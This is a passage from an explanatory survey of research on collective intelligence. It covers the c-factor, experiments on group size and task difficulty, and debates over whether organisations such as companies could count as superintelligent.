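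They also raised the possibility that c measures teamwork. A meta-analysis of 138 studies by Jeffery LePine and colleagues had found a general factor in how well teams plan, coordinate and manage relations between members. This factor correlated at 0.27 with team performance, almost the same correlation as c. The similarity fits Riedl and colleagues' finding that collaboration predicts c best, though it does not prove that the two factors are the same. A group that scores well may have low coordination costs without being unusually good at reasoning.

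### One factor, two or three

If c is a single ability, groups that are good at one kind of task should be good at the others. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019) pooled 13 studies with 745 teams and found an average correlation of 0.001 between performance on different types of task. It proposed three separate factors, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks.

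The near-zero average that Graf and colleagues reported is difficult to reconcile with the raw data. Rowe and colleagues counted correlations between tasks, mostly from the same studies, and found that 163 out of 171 were positive. The near-zero average therefore probably depends a good deal on how Graf and colleagues grouped the tasks and adjusted for whether teams met online or in person. Graf and colleagues described their results as initial.

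In 2022, Valerie Graf-Drasch and colleagues published a fuller analysis that offered a more plausible compromise. They found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, which have a clear route to one correct answer, but several factors for ill-structured tasks, such as planning, creative work and settling conflicts. This would help to explain why Bates and Gupta found a single factor using puzzles while Barlow and Dennis did not find one with their tasks. It would also limit the practical value of c, since much of what organisations do is ill-structured.

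In 2024, Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups and favoured a model with two factors, one for vocabulary and the other for visual puzzles, brainstorming and memory. These roughly match a long-standing distinction in individual psychology between acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. The two-factor model fitted better than a single-factor one but still poorly by usual standards, and one of the researchers' checks suggested keeping three factors. With so few groups, the study provides little evidence about how many factors there are.

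In the same study, c did not predict performance on the Moon survival exercise described earlier. The group test predicted members' grades on university group assignments, with a correlation of 0.47 among the 30 students who shared their grades. But individual IQ scores predicted those grades about as well, with a correlation of 0.40, so the group test may have added little.

The original team has since moved away from a simple single-factor model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) report strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model worked best for established groups, whose members had time to learn to work together. The analysis used 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, the same numbers as the 2021 meta-analysis, so it appears to be a reanalysis of the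 same data and not an independent confirmation.

A hierarchical model can keep c as a general factor above the three narrower ones, much as many psychologists now think of g. But with three narrower factors, this model usually fits the data exactly as well as one in which the three are merely correlated, so good fit alone cannot show that the general factor exists.

### Which predictors have held up

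In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger independent test with 105 pairs of students in Sydney. The pairs solved visual puzzles, trick arithmetic questions and problems in which they had to apply a customer's preferences to a list of products. A single factor emerged, which correlated at 0.65 with the members' individual scores on visual puzzles. The researchers had dropped a fourth task, on geography, because it was only weakly related to the others. That is normal practice when building a test, but it makes a single factor more likely.

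The table below compares these results with those from the 2010 study and Rowe's 29 groups. The figures are correlations with c, except for Rowe's groups, where they are correlations with the total score on the group test.

| Predictor | Woolley and colleagues, 192 groups | Rowe and colleagues, 29 groups | Blanchard and colleagues, 105 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual intelligence | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
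| Social perceptiveness | 0.26 | 0.27 | higher c |
| Unequal speaking turns | −0.41 | 0.19 | no clear effect |
| Share of women | 0.23 | −0.17 | lower c in all-female than all-male pairs |

Social perceptiveness has held up best. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27, almost identical to the original 0.26, but reported a failed replication because it was not statistically significant. With 29 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant. Blanchard and colleagues found a positive effect with a different test of emotion recognition, after allowing for intelligence. They avoided the eyes test partly because it also measures vocabulary, so some of its apparent effect in earlier studies may have come from verbal ability.

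The link between equal turn-taking and group performance looks much less secure. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation with the opposite sign from the original, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In Sydney, about a third of the pairs did much better together than their members did alone, and these pairs shared the conversation less equally than the low-scoring pairs. If one person knows more about a problem, it may help to let that person talk more. Equal turns may matter more in larger groups or on tasks where the useful knowledge is spread among members.

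The effect of having more women in a group seems to depend on the tasks. Blanchard and colleagues found that women's higher social perceptiveness raised c, but that apart from this effect, all-female pairs scored lower than all-male pairs. They thought this might be because their tasks drew on abilities in which men have a small average advantage. The results do not support a general rule about the best mix of men and women.

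### Why a confirmed factor would not show that groups beat individuals

Even if every dispute over c were settled in its favour, and any group's results on one task strongly predicted its results on all others, this would show that some groups are generally better than other groups, but not that any of them are better than a person working alone.

Correlations ignore the overall level of performance. If three groups list 20, 30 and 40 ideas and solve 10, 15 and 20 puzzles, the correlation between the two tasks is perfect. It would still be perfect if poor coordination halved every score. If the brainstorming losses described earlier affected all groups equally, they would not change c. The factor therefore cannot measure process loss, except where some groups lose more than others.

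Testing for a group advantage requires a separate comparison with individuals. *Collective intelligence in teams* therefore treats the c-factor and synergy as two different streams of research. Blanchard and colleagues examined both in one study. On matched sets of visual puzzles, pairs got 80 per cent right, while their members averaged 69 per cent alone. The pairs showed a weak group advantage, but they used twice the labour and were not compared with the better member of each pair.

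Research on the factor also provides little evidence about the effect of group size. The groups in the samples that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had between two and six members, so even a perfect replication would not show what happens in groups of fifty. Carnegie Mellon University lists group size among the predictors of c in the 2021 data, but nobody can safely extrapolate from such a narrow range to organisations with thousands of people. A later experiment used this kind of test on groups of 5 to 40. But c is a relative score, usually with the average group set at zero, so it cannot have a scaling exponent.

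Scoring groups on the IQ scale used for individuals reveals more about the effect of group size. In a study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, which Rowe and colleagues describe, people took a visual reasoning test alone. The researchers then put them into nominal groups of 2 to 20 and used the most popular answer to each question as the group's answer. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, groups of twelve reached the equivalent of 145, and scores kept rising with size. The groups needed almost no coordination, and the questions were multiple choice with one right answer. The result shows that pooling answers helps on such questions, but it doesn't show that a committee of twelve would reason like a person with an IQ of 145.

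Research on c is more relevant to the other way of improving a collective, organising the same people better. Woolley and colleagues suggested that a group's intelligence should be much easier to raise than an individual's, perhaps through better tools for working together. If c is real and general, one such improvement could help with many sorts of problem. But if performance depends mostly on the task, as the results for ill-structured work suggest, organisations would need separate improvements for planning, inventing and negotiating. To test this, researchers would have to change how randomly chosen groups work, then compare their results on several unrelated tasks with those of individuals and nominal groups given the same time.

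## Experiments that vary group size and task, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, several research teams have run experiments much like this, randomly assigning people to work alone or in groups and varying the group size, the task or both. Random assignment avoids a problem in the software studies, which were hard to interpret because promising projects attract more developers.

### Less effort from each person, better results from the team

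Mao and colleagues had objected that the classic loafing studies used overly simple tasks, so they chose a realistic one. After Typhoon Pablo struck the Philippines in December 2012, volunteers from the Standby Task Force, an online relief group, searched tweets for reports of damage and mapped them for the United Nations. The researchers gave the same 1,567 tweets to 47 teams of 1 to 32 people, hired through a website for small paid jobs. Each team had an hour to find tweets about specific damage, write a report on each event and locate it on a map. Members could use chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

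The researchers scored the maps against 49 events that they had verified. Their measure, the F1 score, rewards a team for finding real events and penalises it for false reports. If no report is a duplicate, it equals

2 × correct reports / (reports made + events to find).

Larger teams scored higher. The gains seemed to shrink as teams grew, though not by a statistically significant amount. Many people in the larger teams complained that there were too many members to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better, but smaller teams scored lower. The largest teams did about as well in one hour as the original volunteers had in twelve, even though the volunteers were similar in number and had experienced leaders.

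People in the largest teams still did roughly 30 per cent less work than people working alone, even though their pay depended partly on how long they were active. They also spent about half as much of their effort on classifying events, which takes thought, and about 50 per cent more on filtering out irrelevant tweets, which can take a single click. Mao and colleagues saw this as a new form of loafing. It may partly reflect a shortage of work, since 49 events shared among 32 people come to about one and a half each.

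To test whether teamwork made up for the lost effort, the researchers pooled the reports of people who had worked alone into nominal groups. Small nominal groups generally beat real teams of the same size. But the nominal groups' scores peaked at about eight people and then fell, because each extra person added more errors. Real teams with 16 or more members averaged 0.54, compared with 0.35 for nominal groups of 16 to 18.

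Suppose, for example, that 16 people working separately report 160 different events, including 40 of the 49 real ones. They score only 0.38. A team that reports 40 events, of which 25 are real, scores 0.56 because it has removed most of the false events, even though it has found fewer real ones. In the experiment, too, the nominal groups found a larger share of the real events than the teams did.

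This baseline put the people working alone at a disadvantage because nobody edited their combined list. One extra worker might have deleted many of the errors, or the researchers could have kept only events that at least two people had reported. The large teams beat the combined list, but they might not have if it had been edited. The researchers also had only 18 solo workers, too few to form a nominal group of 32.

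### The best size for a group

Mao's teams had not reached a maximum useful size by 32 people. Tausczik and Huang (2019), in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, found that groups of eight did best on a task that required members to agree on one answer.

In one experiment, 836 people in 55 online groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32 had to choose the best of four job candidates. They discussed the choice on a forum that they could join and leave when they liked. There were 16 facts about the candidates, but each person received only eight. Three-quarters of the group received each common fact, and a quarter received each rare one. All four of the best candidate's strengths were rare facts, so each person's own facts made another candidate look better. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, because no member starts with enough information to see the right answer.

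Groups of four mentioned 38 per cent of the facts in discussion, and groups of 32 mentioned 95 per cent. In groups of four, one person knew each rare fact, and it came up 28 per cent of the time. If each person who knows a fact independently has a 28 per cent chance of mentioning it, the probability that at least one of k such people does so is 1 − 0.72^k. This formula accounts for almost all of the pattern for rare facts.

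| Group size | People who know each rare fact | Calculated share mentioned | Actual share mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 8 | 2 | 48% | 52% |
| 16 | 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 32 | 8 | 93% | 91% |

This fits Tausczik and Huang's finding that people in larger groups were no less likely to contribute a fact, and it also shows that size helped only because more people held each fact. Most earlier experiments had given each rare fact to one person regardless of group size, and reviews of those experiments had found that larger groups did worse.

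On average, 88 per cent of people in a group of four reported the same answer, compared with 57 per cent in a group of 32. Some people left before all the facts had appeared, but even those who stayed agreed less in the larger groups. Twelve of the 14 groups of 32 mentioned more than three-quarters of the rare facts, yet only 25 per cent of their members gave the right answer, the same as if they had picked a candidate at random. Across groups of all sizes, 21 per cent of people were right.

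The evidence that eight is the best group size is weak. Only two of the eleven groups of eight mentioned more than three-quarters of the rare facts, and everyone in those two groups got the answer right. The statistical model also put groups of 32 ahead of groups of 16, whereas a single peak at eight would put groups of 16 ahead. The evidence that large groups collect more facts but agree less is much stronger. It also suggests that large groups can lose accuracy after they have collected the information, when somebody has to combine it. One person with a complete list of the facts could have counted each candidate's strengths in a minute or two.

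Experiments that used the collective intelligence test found a much larger best group size. In *The more the merrier*, Hashmi (2017) first found that groups of 20 consistently beat groups of 4 under different time pressures. Hashmi then tested groups of 5 to 40 and found that scores rose with size and later fell, peaking at about 30 people with a collaboration tool and 25 without one. *Is bigger better* (Hashmi, Shankaranarayanan and Malone, 2022) studied groups that used text chat and shared editing, and put the best size online at between 25 and 35. It contrasted these groups with those in earlier research, which had mostly met in person and had a suggested best size of about five to seven.

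Production blocking may explain much of the difference, because thirty people at keyboards can all type at once. They still have to read what the others write, which takes longer as the group grows, so online tools should raise the limit without removing it.

The group size that gives the highest score may also not be the best use of people. Thirty people could instead form six groups of five and work on six problems. One group of thirty is better only if the improvement in its solution to one problem is worth more than solutions to the other five.

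Probably no single group size is best for every task. In Tausczik and Huang's experiment, a fact had a roughly three-in-four chance of coming up when about four people in the group knew it. To include four such people, a group needs 16 members if a quarter of people know the fact, and 40 if only a tenth do. Groups therefore have to be larger to collect knowledge that fewer people hold, whether or not a group that large can reach agreement.

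### Harder versions of the same task

Comparing group sizes on one task does not show whether groups are more useful for difficult work. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, using a problem they could make harder without changing the kind of task. People assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences as far as possible while obeying rules about who could live with or near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked five versions by how long a computer program needed to find the best solution.

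In one experiment, researchers tested 1,200 people individually, then invited them back and assigned 828 of them to work alone or in groups of three. They combined the people who worked alone into nominal groups, and compared the real groups' performance with that of a random nominal-group member and of the members who had done best in the first round. Choosing the best members by their first-round results makes the best-member baseline fairer than usual, because a manager could also have picked those people in advance.

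Groups scored about an eighth of a standard deviation above a randomly chosen member and slightly below the member with the highest earlier scores. Difficulty did not change this pattern, but it did affect how quickly groups worked compared with individuals. Groups took longer than the fastest individuals on the easiest problems but were just as fast on the hardest, where they had the highest score per minute of any arrangement.

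The timing data help to explain this. Groups wasted time by trying alternatives after they had found their best solution and by being slow to agree to submit an answer. These delays were about the same on easy and hard problems. But groups also reached their best solution sooner on hard problems, and the time saved grew with difficulty until it exceeded the delays. Because coordination takes a roughly fixed amount of time, working in a group is inefficient for a two-minute job but may be worthwhile for a longer one.

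Groups also tried more solutions than individuals did, and a wider range of them, but their best solution was no better than the top individual's. Groups failed to submit their best solution about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the top individual. Saving the best solution automatically would fix part of this. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a manager's choice should depend partly on whether they want the best possible score or a nearly as good one found efficiently.

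Even tasks that researchers call complex can be fairly undemanding. In the harder version of the room-assignment task in *Better together*, a later study, people assigned nine students to six rooms under eight rules and rated the mental load at about 5 out of 9.

### Counting time or counting labour

The efficiency result is based on elapsed time. A group of three that takes six minutes to solve a hard problem uses 18 minutes of labour. Three people who can each solve such a problem alone in six minutes could solve three in that time. The group is therefore useful for one urgent problem but not for a backlog.

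Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, took labour into account, and their results were much less favourable to working together. As part of an existing citizen-science project, 195 people identified animals in photographs from a national park in Mozambique. They first practised alone, either on a mixture of animals or on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart. They then classified photographs of antelopes, alone or in pairs. The researchers compared each pair's speed with the combined speed of its two members when they had first worked alone.

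Pairs were slower by this standard, even when both members had practised on antelopes. Two trained people working together also improved less at naming the species than one trained person working alone. Pairing helped only with naming species, and only when someone with general training worked with a partner who had practised on antelopes. These pairs were more accurate than people with general training working alone or with each other. This result could be due to chance, since the study compared several kinds of pair on five tasks, but a benefit is most plausible in these pairs because one partner knew something useful that the other did not.

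Pairs had little to gain from working together on this task. Each photograph is a separate job, so two people can split a pile between them without talking. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so a person who recognised a waterbuck had no easy way to prove it. In the room-assignment problem, by contrast, moving one student affects where the others can go, and anyone can check whether an arrangement breaks a rule.

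### Ants and people with the same load

A task can also be impossible to split up. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had ants and people move an awkwardly shaped load through a tight space, with the puzzle scaled to their size. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. humans* (2025) describes the load as T-shaped.

Larger groups of ants did better. An individual ant cannot grasp the layout of the puzzle, but when ants pull together, their alignment acts as a kind of memory of what they have been doing. In Pilgrim and colleagues' terms, this is a qualitative gain, because individual ants lack this form of memory.

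People did better than ants on average, but working in groups did not help them. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups of up to 26 people whose communication was restricted did worse than individuals, and the slowest of these groups did worse than the best groups of ants. Unable to discuss the problem, people tended to settle on the most obvious move, which was often wrong. Groups that could communicate freely did about as well as their average member would have done alone.

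One person can already remember and plan, so a group could add little on this puzzle except strength, and a person working alone on a smaller version did not need more strength. Group members also could not try different routes at the same time, because they were all holding the same object. The result is a good illustration of how reaching agreement can make a group lose its better ideas, but a large group had unusually few ways to help on this task.

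### Twenty tasks in one experiment

Taken individually, these experiments support very different conclusions about groups. Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, tried to find out which features of a task explain the differences. They collected 102 tasks from published research and described each one by 24 features, such as whether it has a correct answer, whether people can divide it and how much creative thinking it takes. Online workers rated most of the features.

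The researchers then chose 20 varied tasks and created three difficulty levels for each. They assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six. They randomly combined people who had worked alone into nominal groups to serve as a baseline. The 20 tasks, three difficulty levels and two group sizes gave 120 conditions in which to look for a group advantage.

Groups beat a random member in 93 per cent of the conditions, but they beat the best member in only 26 per cent. By task, they beat a random member on 19 out of 20 and the best member on five. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better. The Moon exercise had shown the same pattern on a single task, and here it held for most of a large set of deliberately varied tasks.

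The group advantage varied by task, so results from a single task can mislead. Groups beat their best member at constructing words. On room assignment, they beat a random member but not the best one. At Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they appear, they beat neither. Hu and colleagues also confirmed that the advantage over a random member on room assignment grew with difficulty, but at Whac-a-Mole the group advantage shrank as the game got harder. Difficulty therefore does not favour groups in general, and may do so only where a harder problem gives members more to divide or check.

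Hu and colleagues then tested whether the features could predict how groups would do on unfamiliar tasks. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict results on the other five. The model's typical error for the strong advantage was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means roughly that a group matched its best member. Predictions based on a traditional classification, which sorts tasks into types such as generating ideas or solving problems, had a typical error of 0.37, no better than predictions that ignored the task.

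An error of 0.28 is still large. If the model predicts that a group will do 10 per cent better than its best member, the group could easily do 20 per cent worse than that member. The model was also tested on only five tasks. It is good evidence that the features matter, but it is not reliable enough for deciding whether to hire a team.

### Why it matters whether people can check an answer

The best predictor of a group advantage was whether the task had a verifiable correct answer. Hu and colleagues measured each feature's importance by scrambling its values and seeing how much worse the predictions became. This feature accounted for about 20 per cent of the model's error for the strong advantage and 15 per cent for the weak one. Creative thinking came next, at just over 10 per cent for each. Groups also did better on tasks they could divide, and worse when they were unsure whether a solution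 would work.

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when answers can be checked, meaning that once one member finds the answer and explains it, the others accept it. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, a group of n people that always recognises the right answer succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^n. A group that accepts an answer only when more than half its members found it independently does much worse.

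| People | Anyone can check the answer | More than half must have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 6 | 88% | 7% |

The same six people are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on whether one of them can convince the rest. When answers can be checked, adding people helps even on very hard problems. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a solution, a thousand people have a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. This kind of search needs little coordination, but it fails if no individual could find the solution.

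Recognising the right answer only brings a group up to the level of its best member. To do better, the group has to combine partial successes. Suppose three people attempt ten word puzzles and each has a 30 per cent chance of solving any one of them. The best of the three will solve about 4.2 on average, but together they will solve about 6.6, because they solve different puzzles and can all see which answers are right. Unscrambling words was one of the tasks on which Hu's groups had the largest advantage. Moral reasoning, where members could not demonstrate that they were right, was one of the worst.

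This also explains why groups beat their best member at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, though both take creative thinking. Members can easily check whether a string of letters is an English word, so they can add words as fast as they think of them, but they spend time arguing about an advertisement because it is hard to tell whether it will attract customers.

The experiments in which groups succeeded at creative tasks used a different baseline from the brainstorming experiments, so their results don't necessarily conflict. When asked to think of ways to group foods, Hu's groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best member of a nominal group. Brainstorming researchers would have compared them with the pooled ideas of the whole nominal group. Three people working separately might well produce more than 1.6 times as many ideas as the best of them, even with duplicates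 removed. Three people could also solve the word puzzles separately and merge their lists of answers.

The 26 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often interaction itself was worthwhile. If somebody could combine the separate answers well, the pooled baseline would be at least as high as the best member's score and often higher, so real groups would have beaten it in at most 26 per cent of conditions.

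Hu and colleagues also did not give groups the same task with and without a way to check answers, which would have been a more direct test. Tasks with checkable answers may have other things in common, such as clearer instructions. Still, the explanation fits a long series of earlier experiments and Graf-Drasch's finding that a single factor of group ability appears on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones.

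### Strangers working for an hour

Nearly all these groups consisted of strangers, and most met only online. Participants in Tausczik and Huang's discussions spent an average of about ten minutes on the task, and each room-assignment problem had a ten-minute limit. Mao's teams had an hour. The largest groups in any of the experiments had 40 people. Hu and colleagues tested the most tasks, but only with groups of three and six, so their study gives little idea of how performance changes with size.

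Short sessions probably overstate some coordination costs, because strangers have to work out how to cooperate and then leave before they can benefit. Mao and colleagues had expected more division of labour and suggested that an hour was too short for it to develop. The real Standby Task Force began as a single team and over time split into specialised teams for monitoring, locating and verifying reports.

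Other coordination costs barely arise in an hour-long experiment, because nobody has to train a replacement for a colleague who leaves, maintain a design someone else wrote years ago or reconcile the plans of two departments. The tasks also have to be simple enough for untrained people to start at once, which excludes most of the work scientists and engineers do in large groups.

The total amount of work is also small. A team of 32 working for an hour puts in 32 hours of labour, less than one person does in a normal working week. These experiments can show how groups gain or lose on jobs of that size, but none has tested a project that takes thousands of people several years.

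## Arguments over whether organisations could be superintelligent, 2012 onward

The largest group in any of these experiments had 40 members, so people who disagree about how intelligent a company or a government is have had to rely on definitions, analogies and a few unusual public projects. Much of the argument comes from people interested in AI. If large organisations are already superintelligent, people have lived with superintelligence for a long time and could use that experience to predict how superintelligent machines would behave.

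### The claim that organisations already qualify

The programmer MacIver argued in *How to build a superintelligence* (2018) that groups of people are already superintelligences, because they reason and can do things far beyond any individual's ability. MacIver added that people have been able to build such groups for about 100,000 years but still seldom design them deliberately. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff.

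Around 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, argued that a superintelligence should match or beat humans at nearly every skill, including composing music and manipulating people. Some organisations drill oil wells better than any individual could, but none is better than the best human at everything. Defenders of the idea that organisations could be superintelligent replied that only the skills an organisation needs for its goals should count, and that a company that needed a flute player would hire one.

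The first reply sets the standard too low, since a program that only plays chess would also meet it. The second is better, because a company can hire someone with a skill much faster than a person can learn it. But a company that hires a flautist can play the flute only as well as that flautist. Hiring can make an organisation as good at many different things as the best person available for each, but not better.

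Other writers compare companies to AI because of the goals companies pursue. The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI". Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* likens them to an imagined AI whose goal is close to, but not quite, helping people. Wei's *The singularity already happened* quotes the post's observation that firms seeking profit have created a lot of value, sometimes harm people, and are very good at getting what they need.

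The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's fear of AI was really a fear of its own kind of capitalism. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted that companies and AI systems might resemble each other but thought this was no reason to dismiss the fear. He noted that fusion power plants would resemble stars, which does not mean that engineers can never build one.

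This comparison is about organisations' goals and gives little evidence about their ability, because an organisation can pursue something most of its members don't want without being any cleverer than they are. In Alexander's example, Facebook's employees know that people value time with friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* proposes judging a company's ability by whether an outsider can find a better way for it to reach its own goals. A weak chess player cannot improve on the moves of a strong chess program, but people can often see what a company is doing wrong. According to a comment on the AI Impacts article, a company's share price commonly jumps when the company drops a policy that investors had known for years was a mistake.

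That is good evidence that companies often fail to use what other people know, but weaker evidence that individuals are generally better at running them, because many outsiders are also sure of improvements that would fail. AI Impacts pointed out in a reply to the comment that the test depends on who the outsider is. A company might do worse than the combined judgement of the stock market and still do better than any one investor.

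### Whether an organisation could improve itself explosively

Some people expect a sufficiently capable AI to improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and so become far more capable very quickly. Organisations also invest in their own abilities by raising money, buying computers and hiring researchers. In 2012, people in the AI debate began asking why the same argument would not apply to organisations.

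Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who used Intel as an example. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips. Better chips allow more detailed simulations and better design software, which help the engineers design the next chips. This feedback loop has produced continued growth but no sudden explosion.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a new tool makes a company 10 per cent better at designing tools, which leads to a further improvement of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 20 per cent. If each improvement instead led to another at least as large, growth would continue until something else stopped it. Chip companies seem to have been in the first situation, since they kept up their pace only by employing far more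 researchers.

According to Arbital, a company's intelligence is limited because it comes almost entirely from its employees, whose brains the company cannot redesign. The company can reorganise its employees, but attempts to do so often produce more bureaucracy. A company that replaced its staff with AI systems would escape this limit, but it would no longer be an example of human collective intelligence.

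Luís Bettencourt and the physicist Geoffrey West offered evidence that growth itself makes companies less efficient. Using data on more than 23,000 listed companies, they found that profit per employee fell as the number of employees rose. But profit is a poor measure of problem-solving. Competition can pass the benefit of a good idea on to customers, and some of the largest employers are retailers that need many people to do fairly simple work.

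### Bostrom's intermediate position and the moving baseline

Bostrom thought that today's groups fall short of collective superintelligence but that they might one day reach it. To show what size alone could do, he imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He thought its civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence.

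How much MegaEarth would achieve depends on how output scales with population. If each doubling cut output per person by 13 to 21 per cent, as in the software projects described earlier, a million times as many people would produce roughly 9,000 to 62,000 times as much. If output instead grew as population to the power of about 0.2, as was found for highly disruptive papers in large scientific fields, they would produce only about 16 times as much. Neither rule is likely to hold over such a range, but the gap between the results shows that we can infer very little about MegaEarth's output from its number of geniuses.

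A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* was more pessimistic than either estimate. Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, yet today's far larger number of trained composers has not included a thousand Mozarts. The commenter concluded that science can recognise and spread only a limited amount of important work, so adding scientists achieves almost nothing. Others replied that general relativity could only be discovered once, and doubted that progress would continue at today's rate with only as many scientists as in the 1700s. Counting famous geniuses is also misleading, because a larger population does not remember proportionally more names.

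Bostrom thought that better networks and institutions among existing people might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but would more probably help humanity solve problems gradually, including how to build other kinds of superintelligence.

In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence is hard to use because it depends on what present-day systems, including groups, can do. Humanity might come close to the threshold by a Pleistocene standard but fall well short by today's. If the level of ability that counts as superintelligence varies with the kind of system or the date, it is unclear why anything special should happen when a system reaches it.

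Another participant replied that Bostrom mainly cared about something that could overpower everyone else alive at the time, so it makes sense to compare a system with its contemporaries. An army with rifles is formidable against one with spears, even if it would do poorly against a modern army.

The reply explains why Bostrom chose the comparison, but the objection still seems right about organisations. No present-day organisation can vastly outperform every present-day organisation, so by this definition none is superintelligent, whatever it can do. It would be clearer to state the baseline each time. Humanity as a whole vastly outperforms any individual across many domains, and probably outperforms Pleistocene humanity by a similar margin, but neither comparison shows how much more it could improve.

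### Wide groups and deep minds

Critics also argue that organisations have the wrong kind of intelligence. A group can do many things at once, but a problem may need a thought that no ordinary mind could have. In 2015 Alexander argued that no team of chimpanzees could learn to write and no team of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster, however large the team. AISafety.info similarly suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

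In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2013) summarised the idea as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". One argument for this is that a processor split into ten parts that can exchange only a little information can never do better than the original and will often do worse. Yudkowsky inferred that four times as many researchers would usually be worth much less than researchers with brains four times as large.

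This argument compares ways to use a fixed amount of computing power. It gives a good reason to prefer one large mind to ten small ones, if both are available. But it does not show that ten people can do no more than one, because an organisation adds brains rather than dividing one up.

Arbital distinguishes tasks by how easily they can be divided among people. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, before computers played the game well, it could have played little better than its strongest player. Arbital suggests that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, which would explain why companies often seem to have worse strategies than their cleverest employees would choose.

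Sometimes, however, dividing the work lets people do something they could not do individually. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned these into instructions, and several dozen workers with little mathematical training, some of them reportedly former hairdressers, did the calculations. The workers only had to add and subtract, so they did not need to know how to calculate a logarithm.

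The same method would even let Alexander's eight-year-olds beat a grandmaster, even if none of them were good at chess. Suppose a chess program needs a billion simple steps to choose a strong move, and a child can do one step every ten seconds for eight hours a day. About 350,000 children could then calculate a move in a day, if the steps could be shared perfectly and nobody made a mistake.

Most people would credit whoever wrote the program, and de Prony's tables likewise depended on the mathematicians at the top. Organisation can therefore give a group abilities that its members lack, but someone has to find the procedure first. No one person has to find all of it. Chess programs became strong over several decades as programmers built on each other's work, so a procedure's depth can also accumulate from many people's contributions.

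Chimpanzees are a doubtful comparison because, unlike people, they cannot read instructions or record a partial result for another chimpanzee to continue. A comment on the AISafety.info article suggests that human-level minds, organised cleverly enough, could imitate a greater mind. That seems right in principle, but it might need far more people or time than anyone has, and nobody knows what instructions those people should follow.

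Besides adding labour, groups correct mistakes. In a 1932 experiment that AI Impacts describes, Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and groups of four. On the problems that anyone solved, the groups succeeded much more often. Nobody solved the last two, but most of the suggestions that groups rejected on those problems were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. A group may therefore follow a long argument more reliably than its members would alone, although it still needs someone to suggest the right next step.

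The physicists are harder to assess because nobody can run the experiment. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry he needed, and the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the final equations at almost the same time, so parts of the problem could evidently be shared. But Grossmann and Hilbert were not average either, and the idea that gravity is a property of space and time came from Einstein.

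### Kasparov versus the World

Chess is a useful test of collective intelligence because a position is hard to divide into independent parts and the result is clear. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played a game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Nielsen reports in *kasparov versus the world* that about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted at least once, and that a typical move attracted more than 5,000 votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had put more effort into this game than into any other and often could not tell who was ahead.

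Most of those voters were much weaker than Kasparov. On one move, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, and obviously bad moves sometimes got as much as 10 per cent. This did little harm, because mistaken voters disagreed with each other. Voting was therefore an easy way to discard bad moves, though it did not find good ones. For example, if 2,500 people vote at random among 30 possible moves and another 2,500 split 60 to 40 between two that experts recommend, the more popular expert move gets about 1,580 votes and a typical random one about 83.

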